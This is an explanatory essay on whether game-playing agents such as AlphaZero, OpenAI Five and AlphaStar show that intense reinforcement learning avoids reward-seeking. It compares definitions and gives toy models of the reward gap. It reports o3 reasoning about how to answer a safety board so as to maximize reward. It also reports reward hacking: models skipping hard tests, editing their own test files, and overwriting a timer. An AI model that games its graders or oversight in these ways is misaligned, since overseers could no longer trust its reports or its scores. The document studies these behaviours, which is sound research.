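# Game-playing agents as evidence on intense training and reward-seeking

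## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In the late 2010s, the method produced several game-playing programs that beat leading human players or the best existing software. DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, to play the online battle game Dota 2. Both developers used what were then enormous amounts of computation to raise the programs' scores. Nobody has reported that any of the programs pursued its score as something separate from winning.

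Large language models now go through reinforcement learning too, after first learning from text, and some of them behave differently. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) follows OpenAI's reasoning model o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Over that period, the model wrote more and more often in its reasoning about how its work would be graded or overseen. In one test, the model fills in a private survey about upgrades to itself and must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. In its reasoning, the model wrote, "Hence we must decide what to answer to board to maximize final reward."

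These observations are hard to reconcile. If hard optimization for a score makes agents pursue the score itself, the game-playing agents should have been early cases. Otherwise, something else must explain the language models' behavior. Possible explanations are that the models had read about graders before the scoring began, that their scores often fit the task badly, and that some of them can access the program that does the scoring. The question is whether the games show that intense training is harmless when the reward fits the task and the agent cannot reach the process that assigns the reward.

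### Reward, policy, episode and self-play

A *reward* is the number that a training process assigns to behaviour and uses to adjust the agent. AlphaZero gets one reward per game, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, determined by applying the rules of the game to the final position (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. AlphaZero's neural network takes in the board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome.

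An *episode* is one complete attempt that the training process scores, such as one game of chess. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses a stricter sense, in which training penalizes an agent for ignoring the consequences of its actions within an episode, but not those that come after it. He points out that a chess game need not be an episode in this sense. The stricter sense matters for claims about motives because most authors take a reward-seeker to want a high reward on the current episode and to have no plans for later ones.

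In *self-play*, an agent's opponents are current or past versions of itself. Quanta Magazine (2018) describes the process in AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero descends. The program started with the rules and no human games, made its first moves at random, and learned from each game what had led to a win and what had not. Its opponent was always about as good as it was, so it could keep learning from the games as it improved.

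A toy case shows how a reward changes a policy. Suppose a policy chooses between two moves in some position with probability one half each. It plays the first move and goes on to win. The simplest learning rules, known as policy-gradient methods, change the policy's adjustable parameters θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, R is the reward, and α is a small step size. The gradient term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen move more likely. The reward scales the step in that direction, and a negative reward reverses it. If each move has one preference score, the standard softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities, and α is 0.2, then a win raises the probability of the chosen move from 0.50 to about 0.55, and a loss lowers it to about 0.45. Training a strong player takes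 a very large number of these small updates.

In AlphaZero, a game's result affects the policy less directly, through tree search and the program's estimates of how positions will end. Tree search simulates continuations of the game before each move, guided partly by those estimates. Training adjusts the estimates toward the actual results and the move probabilities toward those the search produced.

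In both cases the reward comes after the behaviour and from outside the policy, which does not observe it. Reward also strengthens whatever accompanied success. *Reward is not the optimization target*, by the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022), illustrates this with an agent that gets reward only for reaching a goal, which is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. The learning rule does not determine which of these the trained policy pursues, or whether "pursues" is the right word.

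### Two definitions of reward-seeking

Carlsmith compares two engineers, one who tries to make good widgets and one who tries to get good performance reviews. As long as the reviews are accurate, both make the same widgets, so a manager who looks only at widgets cannot tell them apart. The first engineer corresponds to an AI model that pursues the thing its trainers reward, which Carlsmith calls a "training saint". The second corresponds to a "training-gamer", a model that understands the process that trains it and aims to do well according to some part of that process.

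Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it collects a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his pizza example, a reward optimizer would take the reward and skip the meal.

Chess gives a cleaner version. Suppose a fault in the program that records results lets the agent choose between being checkmated for a recorded +1 and checkmating its opponent for a recorded −1. An agent that plays to win would checkmate its opponent, while a reward optimizer would always choose to be checkmated.

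For the test to work, the agent must have some way of knowing about the fault, because an agent that expects the usual record will play for checkmate whatever its motive. Training must also stop during the test. Otherwise each false +1 makes the losing line more likely, and before long any policy will play it, even one with no concept of a scorekeeper. In ordinary training games, the agent never has to choose between winning and getting the score, because the rules that define a win also produce the score.

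The other definition comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Under this definition, a model seeks reward to the extent that it has some representation of its *grader* and acts on its beliefs about what that grader will score highly. A grader is the program, person or other model that scores the model's output. Højmark and colleagues extend the term to test graders and to monitors that watch a model in use.

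To apply their definition in an experiment, researchers can change the model's beliefs about what the grader likes, keep everything else the same as far as possible, and measure how much its behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues do this by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs, and they report that o3's sensitivity to the grader rose during its reinforcement learning.

The two definitions overlap, but each catches cases that the other misses. Turner says explicitly that his test does not require the agent to have any representation of reward. An agent that had drifted by habit into preferring the falsely scored line would therefore count as a reward optimizer under his test, but it would not be seeking reward under the belief-based definition. A coding model might write its text strings in single quotes because it believes the grader scores them higher, yet never fake a result.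 Højmark and colleagues would score this model above zero because it is somewhat sensitive to the grader, but it would fail Turner's test because it never gives up the task.

The definitions also differ in how finely they distinguish cases. Under Turner's, an agent either makes a choice reliably or does not. Højmark and colleagues measure a quantity for a model on a particular kind of input, since a model may ignore its grader in casual chat but attend to it closely on coding tasks.

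Neither definition specifies why the model wants the reward. Carlsmith distinguishes a model that values the reward for itself from one that wants it as a means, like an employee who cares about reviews because they can lead to a raise. Both kinds could take the false +1 in the chess example, if the second expected some benefit from it, and both would change their behaviour on learning that the grader's criteria had changed. Turner's thesis is that trained agents will not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily", so a positive result on his test would not settle whether the thesis had failed.

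Reward-seeking here means acting on a representation of the reward or its source, so that the behaviour would change if the agent's beliefs about what earns reward changed. This belief-based definition is more useful than the choice test for questions about training, because an experimenter can vary those beliefs. The choice test gives better intuitions about games, where it is hard to say what an agent's beliefs about its grader would be.

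### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting high reward without doing the intended task, and an agent can do it without representing reward. The standard example is an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It earned points by hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle and crash into the same targets indefinitely instead of finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues explicitly exclude this agent from reward-seeking, since nothing suggests that it had any grasp of its situation. Training updates had strengthened a behavior that earned points.

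A model can also seek reward without hacking, because a reward-seeker whose grader rewards exactly the intended behaviour will do the intended thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) state that neither hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. Their example is a model that has learned to mark difficult software tests as "skip" and does so without thinking about who is scoring. They add that a model whose hacks are varied and sophisticated is more likely to be a general reward-seeker, so it is reasonable to look for reward-seeking in models that hack, though hacking is poor proof of it.

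Some of the confusion comes from the term "reward hacking". In a later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that the term has covered two behaviours since researchers first defined it in 2016. One is trying to raise the numerical signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. The other is finding an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. Turner thinks nearly all the reward hacking observed so far is of the second kind. The distinction is less clear in practice. A commenter on the essay raised the case of a model that was told to make a function run fast and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero.

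### The argument from games

Two conditions set chess apart from boat racing and from much language model training. Chess has a *matching reward*, one that is high exactly when the agent has done the intended task. CoastRunners lacks this because an agent can score points without finishing the race. Chess also has no *reachable reward channel*, meaning a route by which the agent's actions can alter how the training process computes or records its reward. AlphaZero can only make legal moves, and no legal move changes the scoring rule. A coding model that can edit the files containing its own tests has such a channel, and Højmark and colleagues describe two models that learned to use it. Some game agents have rewards that match the intended task less exactly than AlphaZero's. OpenAI Five received a *shaped reward*, with extra reward for intermediate achievements to speed up learning, so its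 total reward did not exactly reflect whether it won.

The *reward gap* is the extra training reward that a reward-seeking policy earns over a policy that simply does the task. It is zero when both conditions hold. In chess, for example, a policy can earn at most +1 per game, and only by winning.

*Training intensity* is how hard the process optimizes outcomes, which one can measure in episodes, updates or computation. With that, the argument from games has four premises and a conclusion:

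1. AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar went through extremely intense training for reward.
2. None of them visibly sought reward as something apart from winning.
3. If any of them had been seeking reward, it would have shown.
4. Other agents resemble these three in whatever decides whether intense training produces reward-seeking.
5. Therefore training intensity by itself never produces reward-seeking.

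The conclusion is the *broad claim*. The more modest *narrow claim* is that intense training did not produce visible reward-seeking in games with a matching reward and no reachable channel. The narrow claim is little more than a description of the record and its circumstances, and it is hard to dispute beyond quibbles about OpenAI Five's shaped reward. It does not depend on assuming that reward-seeking would have been visible or that other agents are similar.

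The broad claim needs both premises, and both look doubtful. An agent that wanted only the +1 would also have played to win, since winning is the only way to get it in chess. As for similarity, game agents that did not become reward-seekers would show only that intense training does not always produce reward-seeking, not that it never does. Several conditions may have prevented it in their case: their reward fitted the task, they could not tamper with the scoring, and they had never read about rewards or graders.

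People usually want the games to support a claim between the narrow and the broad one, that intense training is safe for any agent, including a language model, provided that the reward matches the task and the agent cannot reach the reward channel. This intermediate claim goes well beyond the evidence from games, because it also covers agents that already know what a grader is when training begins. It is more cautious than the broad claim, since it allows that intense training on a faulty score could produce reward-seeking. If a language model became more sensitive to its grader when trained with one that was accurate and out of its reach, that would be direct evidence against the intermediate claim but would not affect the narrow claim about games.

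## How AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were trained and rewarded

The argument from games assumes that the developers of all three systems optimized very hard for a reward that recorded who won. AlphaZero fits that description almost exactly. AlphaStar also received rewards for following strategies from human games, and OpenAI Five received rewards for gold, experience, towers and much else, so the term "exact game reward" applies only loosely to those two.

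### AlphaZero

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, starting from random parameters. Training repeats a cycle. The program plays a game against itself. Before every move, a tree search simulates 800 continuations and returns a probability for each legal move, and the program draws its move from those probabilities. When the game ends, the program scores the final position under the rules and stores the result z. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

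l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the result the network predicted from a position, p is the list of move probabilities it gave, and π is the list the search returned. The first term pulls the predicted results toward the actual ones, the second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those from the search, and the third discourages large parameters. The next games use the updated network.

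The reward z appears only in the first term, so a game's result affects the policy only indirectly. If the network predicted 0.2 for a position and went on to win (z = 1), the squared error is 0.64, and the update raises that prediction. Later searches then favour moves that lead to the position.

For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this cycle for nine hours, during which AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself. Shogi took 12 hours and 24 million games, and Go took 34 hours and 21 million. Each run updated the parameters 700,000 times, using 4,096 positions per update. Training took so few hours because 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs (chips built for neural networks) played the games while 64 newer ones computed the updates. Playing the chess games on a single first-generation TPU would have taken about five years.

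AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained program won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws. In Go, it beat a version of the earlier program AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40.

AlphaZero received no reward for capturing pieces or holding the centre of the board. Of the three agents' rewards, its was the closest to the game's own result, differing only in very long games of chess and shogi, which Silver and colleagues stopped after a maximum length and recorded as draws. A player in a lost position could therefore have improved its reward from −1 to 0 by prolonging the game, and the network's inputs included the number of moves played so far. Silver and colleagues report no such stalling,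 and the cap probably affected few results.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the other team's main building, the ancient. A match lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per match. Each hero was controlled by its own copy of the same network, which had about 159 million parameters.

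Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a training loop that does not wait for matches to finish:

1. Tens of thousands of processors play matches. In 80% of them the current network plays itself, and in the other 20% it plays an older version, so that it does not forget how to beat strategies it has left behind.
2. After every 256 decisions, or about 34 seconds of play, each machine sends its record of the game to a bank of graphics processors.
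3. Those processors compute updates with proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method. In place of the raw reward R, it uses the advantage, which measures how much better things went than the network had predicted. It also limits how far one batch of data can move the policy.
4. After 32 updates, a new version of the network takes over the play.

Berner and colleagues wanted OpenAI Five to beat professional players. A win comes only at the end of a game, when it is hard to tell which of thousands of decisions led to it, so they used a shaped reward. They set its weights at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards.

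OpenAI Five's reward function gives every hero on the team 5 for winning, 6 for destroying a barracks, between 2.25 and 4.5 for a tower, and up to 5 for wearing down the enemy ancient's health. Other rewards go to the individual hero: 0.006 for each unit of gold gained, 0.002 for each point of experience, 2 for regaining a full bar of health, and −1 for dying. A hero also receives −0.6 for killing an enemy hero. Berner and colleagues used this penalty to reduce the total reward for a kill, which already brings a lot of gold and experience.

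The training process then adjusts these raw amounts in three ways. It multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise collect most of their reward late in the match. It shares rewards among teammates according to a setting called *team spirit*, written τ. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

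rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five heroes on a team share their rewards equally. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the run. Finally, the opposing team's average reward is subtracted from each hero's reward, so the rewards across both teams sum to zero.

Suppose a hero gains 100 gold ten minutes into a match. The raw reward is 0.6, and the time factor cuts it to 0.36. At τ = 0 the hero keeps all 0.36, while at τ = 1 each of the five teammates gets 0.072. Either way, each of the five opponents loses 0.072, so the ten rewards add up to zero. Without this subtraction, two copies of the same network could both have scored well by leaving each other alone and collecting gold.

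The intermediate rewards were large compared with the reward for winning. In the opening minutes, with τ = 1, each hero on a team that gathered about 4,200 gold received as much reward as for a win. Training also discounted future rewards. At the longest horizon OpenAI used, 840 seconds, a win 30 minutes away counted for about 12% of its value (0.6 instead of 5). So early in a match, the learning signal must have come mostly from gold, experience and buildings.

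This reward might still have favoured the same play as a reward for winning alone. Berner and colleagues modelled it loosely on potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a score attached to each game state. Under that scheme, an agent cannot profit from repeatedly returning to the same states, and the shaping does not change the best policy. They note that these guarantees do not apply to their version, in which, for instance, a hero keeps the reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold. In a small test without the intermediate rewards, the agent still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, but it needed far more data.

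OpenAI's main run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019, with 180 days of actual training. It used 480 to 1,536 GPUs for the updates and 80,000 to 172,800 CPU cores to run the matches. By early April 2019 it had published about 220,000 versions of the network, which implies roughly 7 million updates. Each update used at least 983,000 timesteps of 0.133 seconds, for a total of nearly 30,000 years of play from one team's side. Reuse of some data would lower that estimate, and the larger batches in parts of the run would raise it.

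In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them, though OpenAI counted the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned as wins. The agent could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts handled tasks such as buying items.

OpenAI also trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. After two months and about a fifth of the main run's compute, Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. The main run therefore used far more training than it needed to reach its final level of play, partly because the game and the network kept changing during training. Berner and colleagues carried the learned parameters across more than twenty such changes.

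At one stage, all five of OpenAI Five's heroes stayed together on one of the map's three main paths and fought whoever came along. This earned more reward in the short run but less in the long run, because the team gave up the resources on the other paths. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to paths and deducting 0.15 from the reward for each second a hero spent on the wrong one. A later comparison suggested that the penalty may have been unnecessary.

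In Rerun, an item called Divine Rapier set off a feedback loop that made the agents weaker. Their reward fell along with their skill, so they were failing to learn rather than exploiting the score.

While debugging OpenAI Five, a team member accidentally found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero raised its win rate to about 55% against the unaltered version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not found the improvement. They could not explain why zero would be a special value for these parameters. The finding shows that two policies could earn nearly equal reward but differ in how often they won.

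### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a game of economic planning and combat, usually between two players. Each player chooses one of three races with different units and buildings, gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy every enemy building. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained networks to imitate people in the top 22% of the rankings by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games. They then refined the networks on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Before any reinforcement learning, the resulting agents ranked above 84% of human players.

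Reinforcement learning then ran in a *league*, a growing collection of agents and saved copies of them:

1. For each race, one main agent trains partly against itself and partly against past players, with more games against the opponents that give it most trouble.
2. Main exploiters play against the main agents and look for weaknesses in them.
3. League exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole collection.
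4. Game results update each agent by a policy-gradient method, and the league keeps adding frozen copies as new opponents.

The exploiters regularly restart from the imitation stage, which keeps them varied. DeepMind (2019) states that the league itself began only with agents trained by imitation, not with agents from earlier experiments.

AlphaStar's main reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for delay. In this respect it is closer to AlphaZero's reward than to OpenAI Five's. Vinyals and colleagues added other signals because an agent exploring by trial and error is very unlikely to discover a long plan, such as building an air force and learning to use it.

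During part of the training, AlphaStar's main agents received a summary, called z, of a human player's strategy in one game. It listed the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The agents earned *pseudo-rewards* for matching z. One was based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one build order into another. For example, if z listed a worker, a pylon and a gateway, and the agent built a worker, a gateway and a pylon, the distance was two. Another was based on the number of mismatches between the kinds of things listed in z and those the agent made. Each type of pseudo-reward was active 25% of the time and had its own estimate of future reward.

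The training objective also penalizes the agent whenever its action probabilities move away from those learned by imitation. This penalty pulls the policy towards human play throughout training, though it is not a reward for anything that happens in the game. Vinyals and colleagues call their use of human data critical to good performance.

AlphaStar's training therefore rewarded more than winning. An agent following an inferior z could lose a match and still receive pseudo-reward for following it closely. The versions DeepMind tested against people received no z and were free to choose their own strategy.

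AlphaStar's twelve agents trained for 44 days, each on 32 third-generation TPUs and with 16,000 matches running at once. For each agent, a central machine processed about 50,000 decisions per second. With an average of 0.37 seconds between observations, that is roughly one to two thousand years of play per agent, depending on whether the rate includes data used a second time. The final agents played 30 ranked games with each race on the game's official server, under anonymous accounts. They reached Grandmaster level, the highest league, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Vinyals and colleagues caution that these games do not measure how easily a repeat opponent could exploit AlphaStar.

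The oddities recorded for AlphaStar concern strategy. Vinyals and colleagues looked among the saved agents for rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A reliably beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They counted about 3 million cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that involved main agents alone. They also found that letting an agent act faster made it weaker, possibly because it refined small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies.

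### What the agents could observe and change

As far as their developers' descriptions show, none of the three systems could access its reward channel. All three had some information about how their reward was computed.

AlphaZero's chess network receives the positions of the pieces over the last eight steps, the side to move, castling rights, and counts of repetitions and moves. It outputs probabilities over 4,672 possible moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. Neither the inputs nor the outputs include the reward. During search, however, AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to score simulated games that reach an end, and the same rules determine the game outcome z.

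OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at each step, including positions, health, gold and cooldowns. None was a running total of reward, but two inputs described part of the reward function. One gave each hero's assigned paths, which determined where it would incur the penalty. The other, included only briefly, gave the current value of team spirit. It was part of an experiment in which OpenAI picked one of four values at random for each match and let the agent see which one applied. OpenAI soon dropped the experiment, but 128 parameters remained from it, and setting them to zero later improved play.

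OpenAI Five's actions were game commands such as moving, attacking, casting a spell or using an item, and they could change the reward only by changing what happened in the match. Dota 2's logic runs to hundreds of thousands of lines, and a bug in it might have let an agent gain gold illegitimately. That would have been reward hacking through the game, even though the program that calculated the reward still worked as designed.

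AlphaStar received lists of units, a map and player statistics, which left out most of the information hidden from human players. Its actions were also game commands, and a monitoring layer limited it to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. During training only, the part of the system that estimates future reward also received the opponent's observations. The policy did receive information about what the pseudo-rewards favoured, through the strategy summary z. When z changed, so did the rewarded behaviour, and the agent had learned to adjust its play to match. This resembles the belief-based definition of reward-seeking, but z also works as an instruction, and an agent that follows instructions would respond to it in the same way as an agent that wants the reward for following them.

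| | AlphaZero | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | +1, 0 or −1 for the result; overlong chess and shogi games count as draws | 5 for a win, plus weighted rewards for gold, experience, health, buildings and other events; zero-sum | +1, 0 or −1 for the result, plus pseudo-rewards for following human strategies |
| Intensity | 44 million chess games; 700,000 updates; 9 hours on 5,064 TPUs | About 7 million updates; 180 days of training; up to 1,536 graphics processors for updates alone | 12 agents; 44 days on 32 TPUs each |
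| Starting point | Random parameters | Random play, with some scripted decisions | Imitation of 971,000 human games |
| Information about the reward | Game rules, used in search | Assigned paths; briefly, the team-spirit setting | Strategy summary z, when in use |
| Power to change how reward is computed | None | None described | None described |

### What the developers tested

Neither Silver and colleagues nor Vinyals and colleagues report a test for reward-seeking, and Berner and colleagues do not appear to report one either. All three groups measured playing strength. They also studied topics such as AlphaZero's choice of openings, the effect of batch size on OpenAI Five, and the contribution of each part of AlphaStar's league.

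Berner and colleagues came closest to studying motives. They observed that it is often hard to infer what a trained agent intends, such as whether it plans to take a tower or is only doing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. They trained small additional networks to predict future events from OpenAI Five's internal state. In the first game against OG, the predicted chances of two heroes helping to destroy a tower rose as they attacked it and fell when opponents chased them off. Another network predicted the probability of winning. The results indicate that the agent's internal state carried information about upcoming events in the match, but not whether the agent valued the tower, the win or the reward attached to them.

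Researchers could have used the team-spirit experiment to test for reward-seeking by telling the agent that team spirit was low, leaving the game and the actual reward unchanged, and checking whether the heroes became more selfish. Even a clear effect might not have shown reward-seeking, since the agent could have learned a selfish style and a cooperative style without any concept of reward. But the test would have measured how the agent responded to information about its reward. Berner and colleagues report only that the randomization did not help.

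### Compute compared with language models

Of the three groups, only Berner and colleagues, who trained OpenAI Five, give a total for training computation, which they estimate at 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² operations. This covers only the processors that computed updates, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. A similar number of graphics processors ran the network during play, and counting them might roughly double the figure. Berner and colleagues advise taking the number "with a large grain of salt" because it leaves out work done before restarts. They also write that AlphaStar's training matched or slightly exceeded the scale of theirs.

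Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* includes a 2025 estimate by Ege Erdil for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model trained to reason at length before answering. Erdil estimates that its reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations and generated about 2 trillion tokens (word fragments). The operation count is about nine times that of OpenAI Five's updates, or four to five times if the processors OpenAI Five used during play are included. Epoch AI warns that the estimate has many uncertainties.

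The wider range for that period overlaps with the compute used to train the game-playing agents. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* puts most reasoning training between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, with about 10²³ for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 10²⁰ for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. These figures are hard to compare because some developers' reasoning phases include training on worked examples as well as reinforcement learning. Most frontier developers have disclosed little about how they train these models, and newer runs could lie well above the range. Ord writes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the large increases so far were possible because language models started from a very low base. He expects increases of that size to become impractical soon.

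The game agents are no longer an extreme case in total computation, but the amount of feedback they received remains comparable to that of language models. OpenAI Five's updates processed at least 7 trillion timesteps, against R1's estimated 2 trillion tokens, although a timestep in a game and a token in an answer are very different units. Assuming R1's answers averaged 10,000 tokens, its training covered about 200 million answers, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million chess games.

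The game-playing agents are still extreme cases, because reward accounted for so much of their training. R1's reinforcement learning cost about a fifth as much as its earlier training on text, and it started from a model that could already write and solve problems. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five had no earlier training, and AlphaStar's only taught it to imitate human play of one game. Each game-playing agent did all its reinforcement learning on a single game.

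These measures matter for the argument's first premise, that the game agents were trained extremely intensely. If reward-seeking depends on the total amount of optimization, language models are now the harder test, and the games provide little evidence about training on a larger scale. If it depends instead on how much of an agent's behaviour comes from reward, AlphaZero and OpenAI Five are still the stronger cases.

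## The case that intense training is harmless when reward and task coincide

Training strengthens whatever earns more reward than the alternatives. In chess, an agent that seeks reward earns no more than one that tries to win, so 44 million games favour the reward-seeker no more than one game does. On this view, the record of the game-playing agents is unsurprising, and the same record would be expected of any agent whose reward matches its task and that cannot reach its reward channel.

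### What selection for reward selects

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner disputes the common inference that because training selects agents for high reward, trained agents will aim at reward. As in his example of the red goal object, selection for reward is equally selection for whatever always accompanies it, which in chess includes checkmate. Turner adds that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that animals aim at inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of their genes they and their relatives pass on), since evolution selected them for it. He concedes that this shows only that the inference is too weak, and that reinforcement learning might still produce reward-seekers for some other reason.

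Turner's positive argument is that updates strengthen the computations a network is running when it is rewarded. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing information about trash and cans, so the updates strengthen rules such as "if there is trash in view, grab it". Later the robot learns that the button controls its training. Turner sees no reason for it to try to press the button, because training has never strengthened a decision aimed at the button.

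One objection is that an early agent might think "putting trash away leads to reward", and that training would then strengthen that thought. Turner answers that if the room is blue, the agent might equally well think "putting trash away leads to a blue wall", and nobody expects it to become obsessed with blue walls. This is a good answer for an agent that starts from random parameters, but a weaker one for a language model, which has read much more about rewards and graders than about the walls of its training environment. Turner says that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations "in a way which I have not yet tried to analyze".

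He also added a note in 2023 that limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as the one OpenAI used for OpenAI Five. AlphaZero's tree search falls outside that limit, and people dispute whether the search makes AlphaZero a reward maximizer.

### A model of the reward gap

To make the argument precise, suppose a policy acts from a reward-seeking disposition in a share x of its episodes and from a task-directed disposition in the rest. If the task-directed episodes earn an average reward of R and the reward-seeking episodes earn an average of R + g, where g is the reward gap, the policy's average reward is R + gx.

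Let L be the log-odds of reward-seeking, ln(x / (1 − x)), and let training adjust L with step size e. An ordinary gradient step changes L in proportion to how much the average reward changes with L:

ΔL = e · g · x(1 − x)

The *natural gradient* divides this by how strongly the policy's behaviour responds to a change in L. Here that quantity is also x(1 − x), so it cancels:

ΔL = e · g

In this form, the log-odds rise by the same amount at every update. If reward-seeking starts at a share of one in a million, L starts at about −13.8 and must rise to 0 for the share to reach one half. With e = 1 and g = 0.001, that takes about 13,800 updates. If g = 0, the share stays at one in a million however many updates there are.

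| Reward gap g | Updates to reach one half, natural gradient | Updates to reach one half, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,380 | 100 million |
| 0.001 | 13,800 | 1 billion |
| 0.0001 | 138,000 | 10 billion |
| 0 | never | never |

Intense training multiplies the effect of a reward gap but cannot create a gap. Over 700,000 updates, the number AlphaZero received, a gap of 0.00002 would be enough to raise the share from one in a million to one half under the natural gradient with a step size of 1. That step size is arbitrary, so this is not an estimate for AlphaZero, but it shows that after long training, a reward that nearly matches the task can lead to the opposite result from one that matches it exactly.

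### Where the model is too simple

Under the ordinary gradient, a rare disposition grows very slowly at first, because it seldom appears and so training seldom strengthens it. Real training methods follow neither the ordinary gradient nor the natural gradient exactly, and the difference between the two is very large when the starting share is tiny but shrinks as that share grows. If reward-seeking starts at 1% and g is 0.001, it reaches one half after about 4,600 updates under the natural gradient and about 108,000 under the ordinary one. The slow start therefore protects an agent that begins without any concept of reward, but a language model may lack this protection.

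The ordinary gradient also complicates the case in which the gap is zero. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety research group Geodesic, adds a third behaviour that earns less than the other two. While training is still eliminating that behaviour, the two successful ones both grow, but the more common one gets larger updates and so grows faster. Geodesic proves that the more common behaviour's lead keeps growing for as long as training continues.

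Suppose a policy fails in 90% of episodes, succeeds out of interest in the task in 8%, and succeeds out of interest in the reward in 2%. A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. By the time ordinary-gradient training has cut failures to 1%, the task motive accounts for about 98% of episodes and the reward motive for about 1%. If the reward motive instead starts at 8% and the task motive at 2%, the reward motive ends at about 98%. Under the natural gradient, the original ratio of four to one would persist. A reward that matches the task can thus entrench reward-seeking that was already the more common motive, even though reward-seeking never earns more than interest in the task.

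Real training also learns from samples, so chance affects which behaviours turn up. Geodesic simulated runs that began with equal shares of two equally rewarded behaviours. Different runs came to favour different behaviours, depending on which appeared more often in the first few steps. Larger batches and smaller update steps reduced the differences between runs. A disposition that starts at one in a million is unlikely to gain much by chance, because it will hardly ever appear in a batch.

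A more serious difficulty is that the gap may change as the agent learns. *Physics of RL*, a toy model from 2026, divides training attempts by whether the agent reasons about how it will be graded. Each kind has its own success rate, which improves with practice and can eventually become perfect. Reward-seeking attempts can do better for a while, either because they start out more successful or because they improve faster, but the gap closes once the other attempts catch up.

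A temporary gap can be enough to make reward-seeking common, because its effect in the simple model depends on the sum of the gap over all updates. If g starts at 0.03 and shrinks steadily to zero over 1,000 updates, the log-odds rise by 15, which takes reward-seeking from one in a million to about 77%. It then stays there, since nothing in the model lowers it. This could happen even when the reward matches the task perfectly, because policies that are still learning might get the program right sooner by thinking about what the tests check.

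*Physics of RL* also predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because attending to the grader can help in every environment, while a trick learned in one may be useless in the next. In the simulations, more environments could make up for a lower starting share of reward-seeking, and the boundary was roughly straight on a log-log plot. This result assumes that reward-seeking is more successful on average and transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. Nobody has tested these assumptions on language models, and *Physics of RL* describes several of them as unrealistic. If they are roughly right, though, reward-seeking was least likely to appear in the game-playing agents, because each one trained on only one game.

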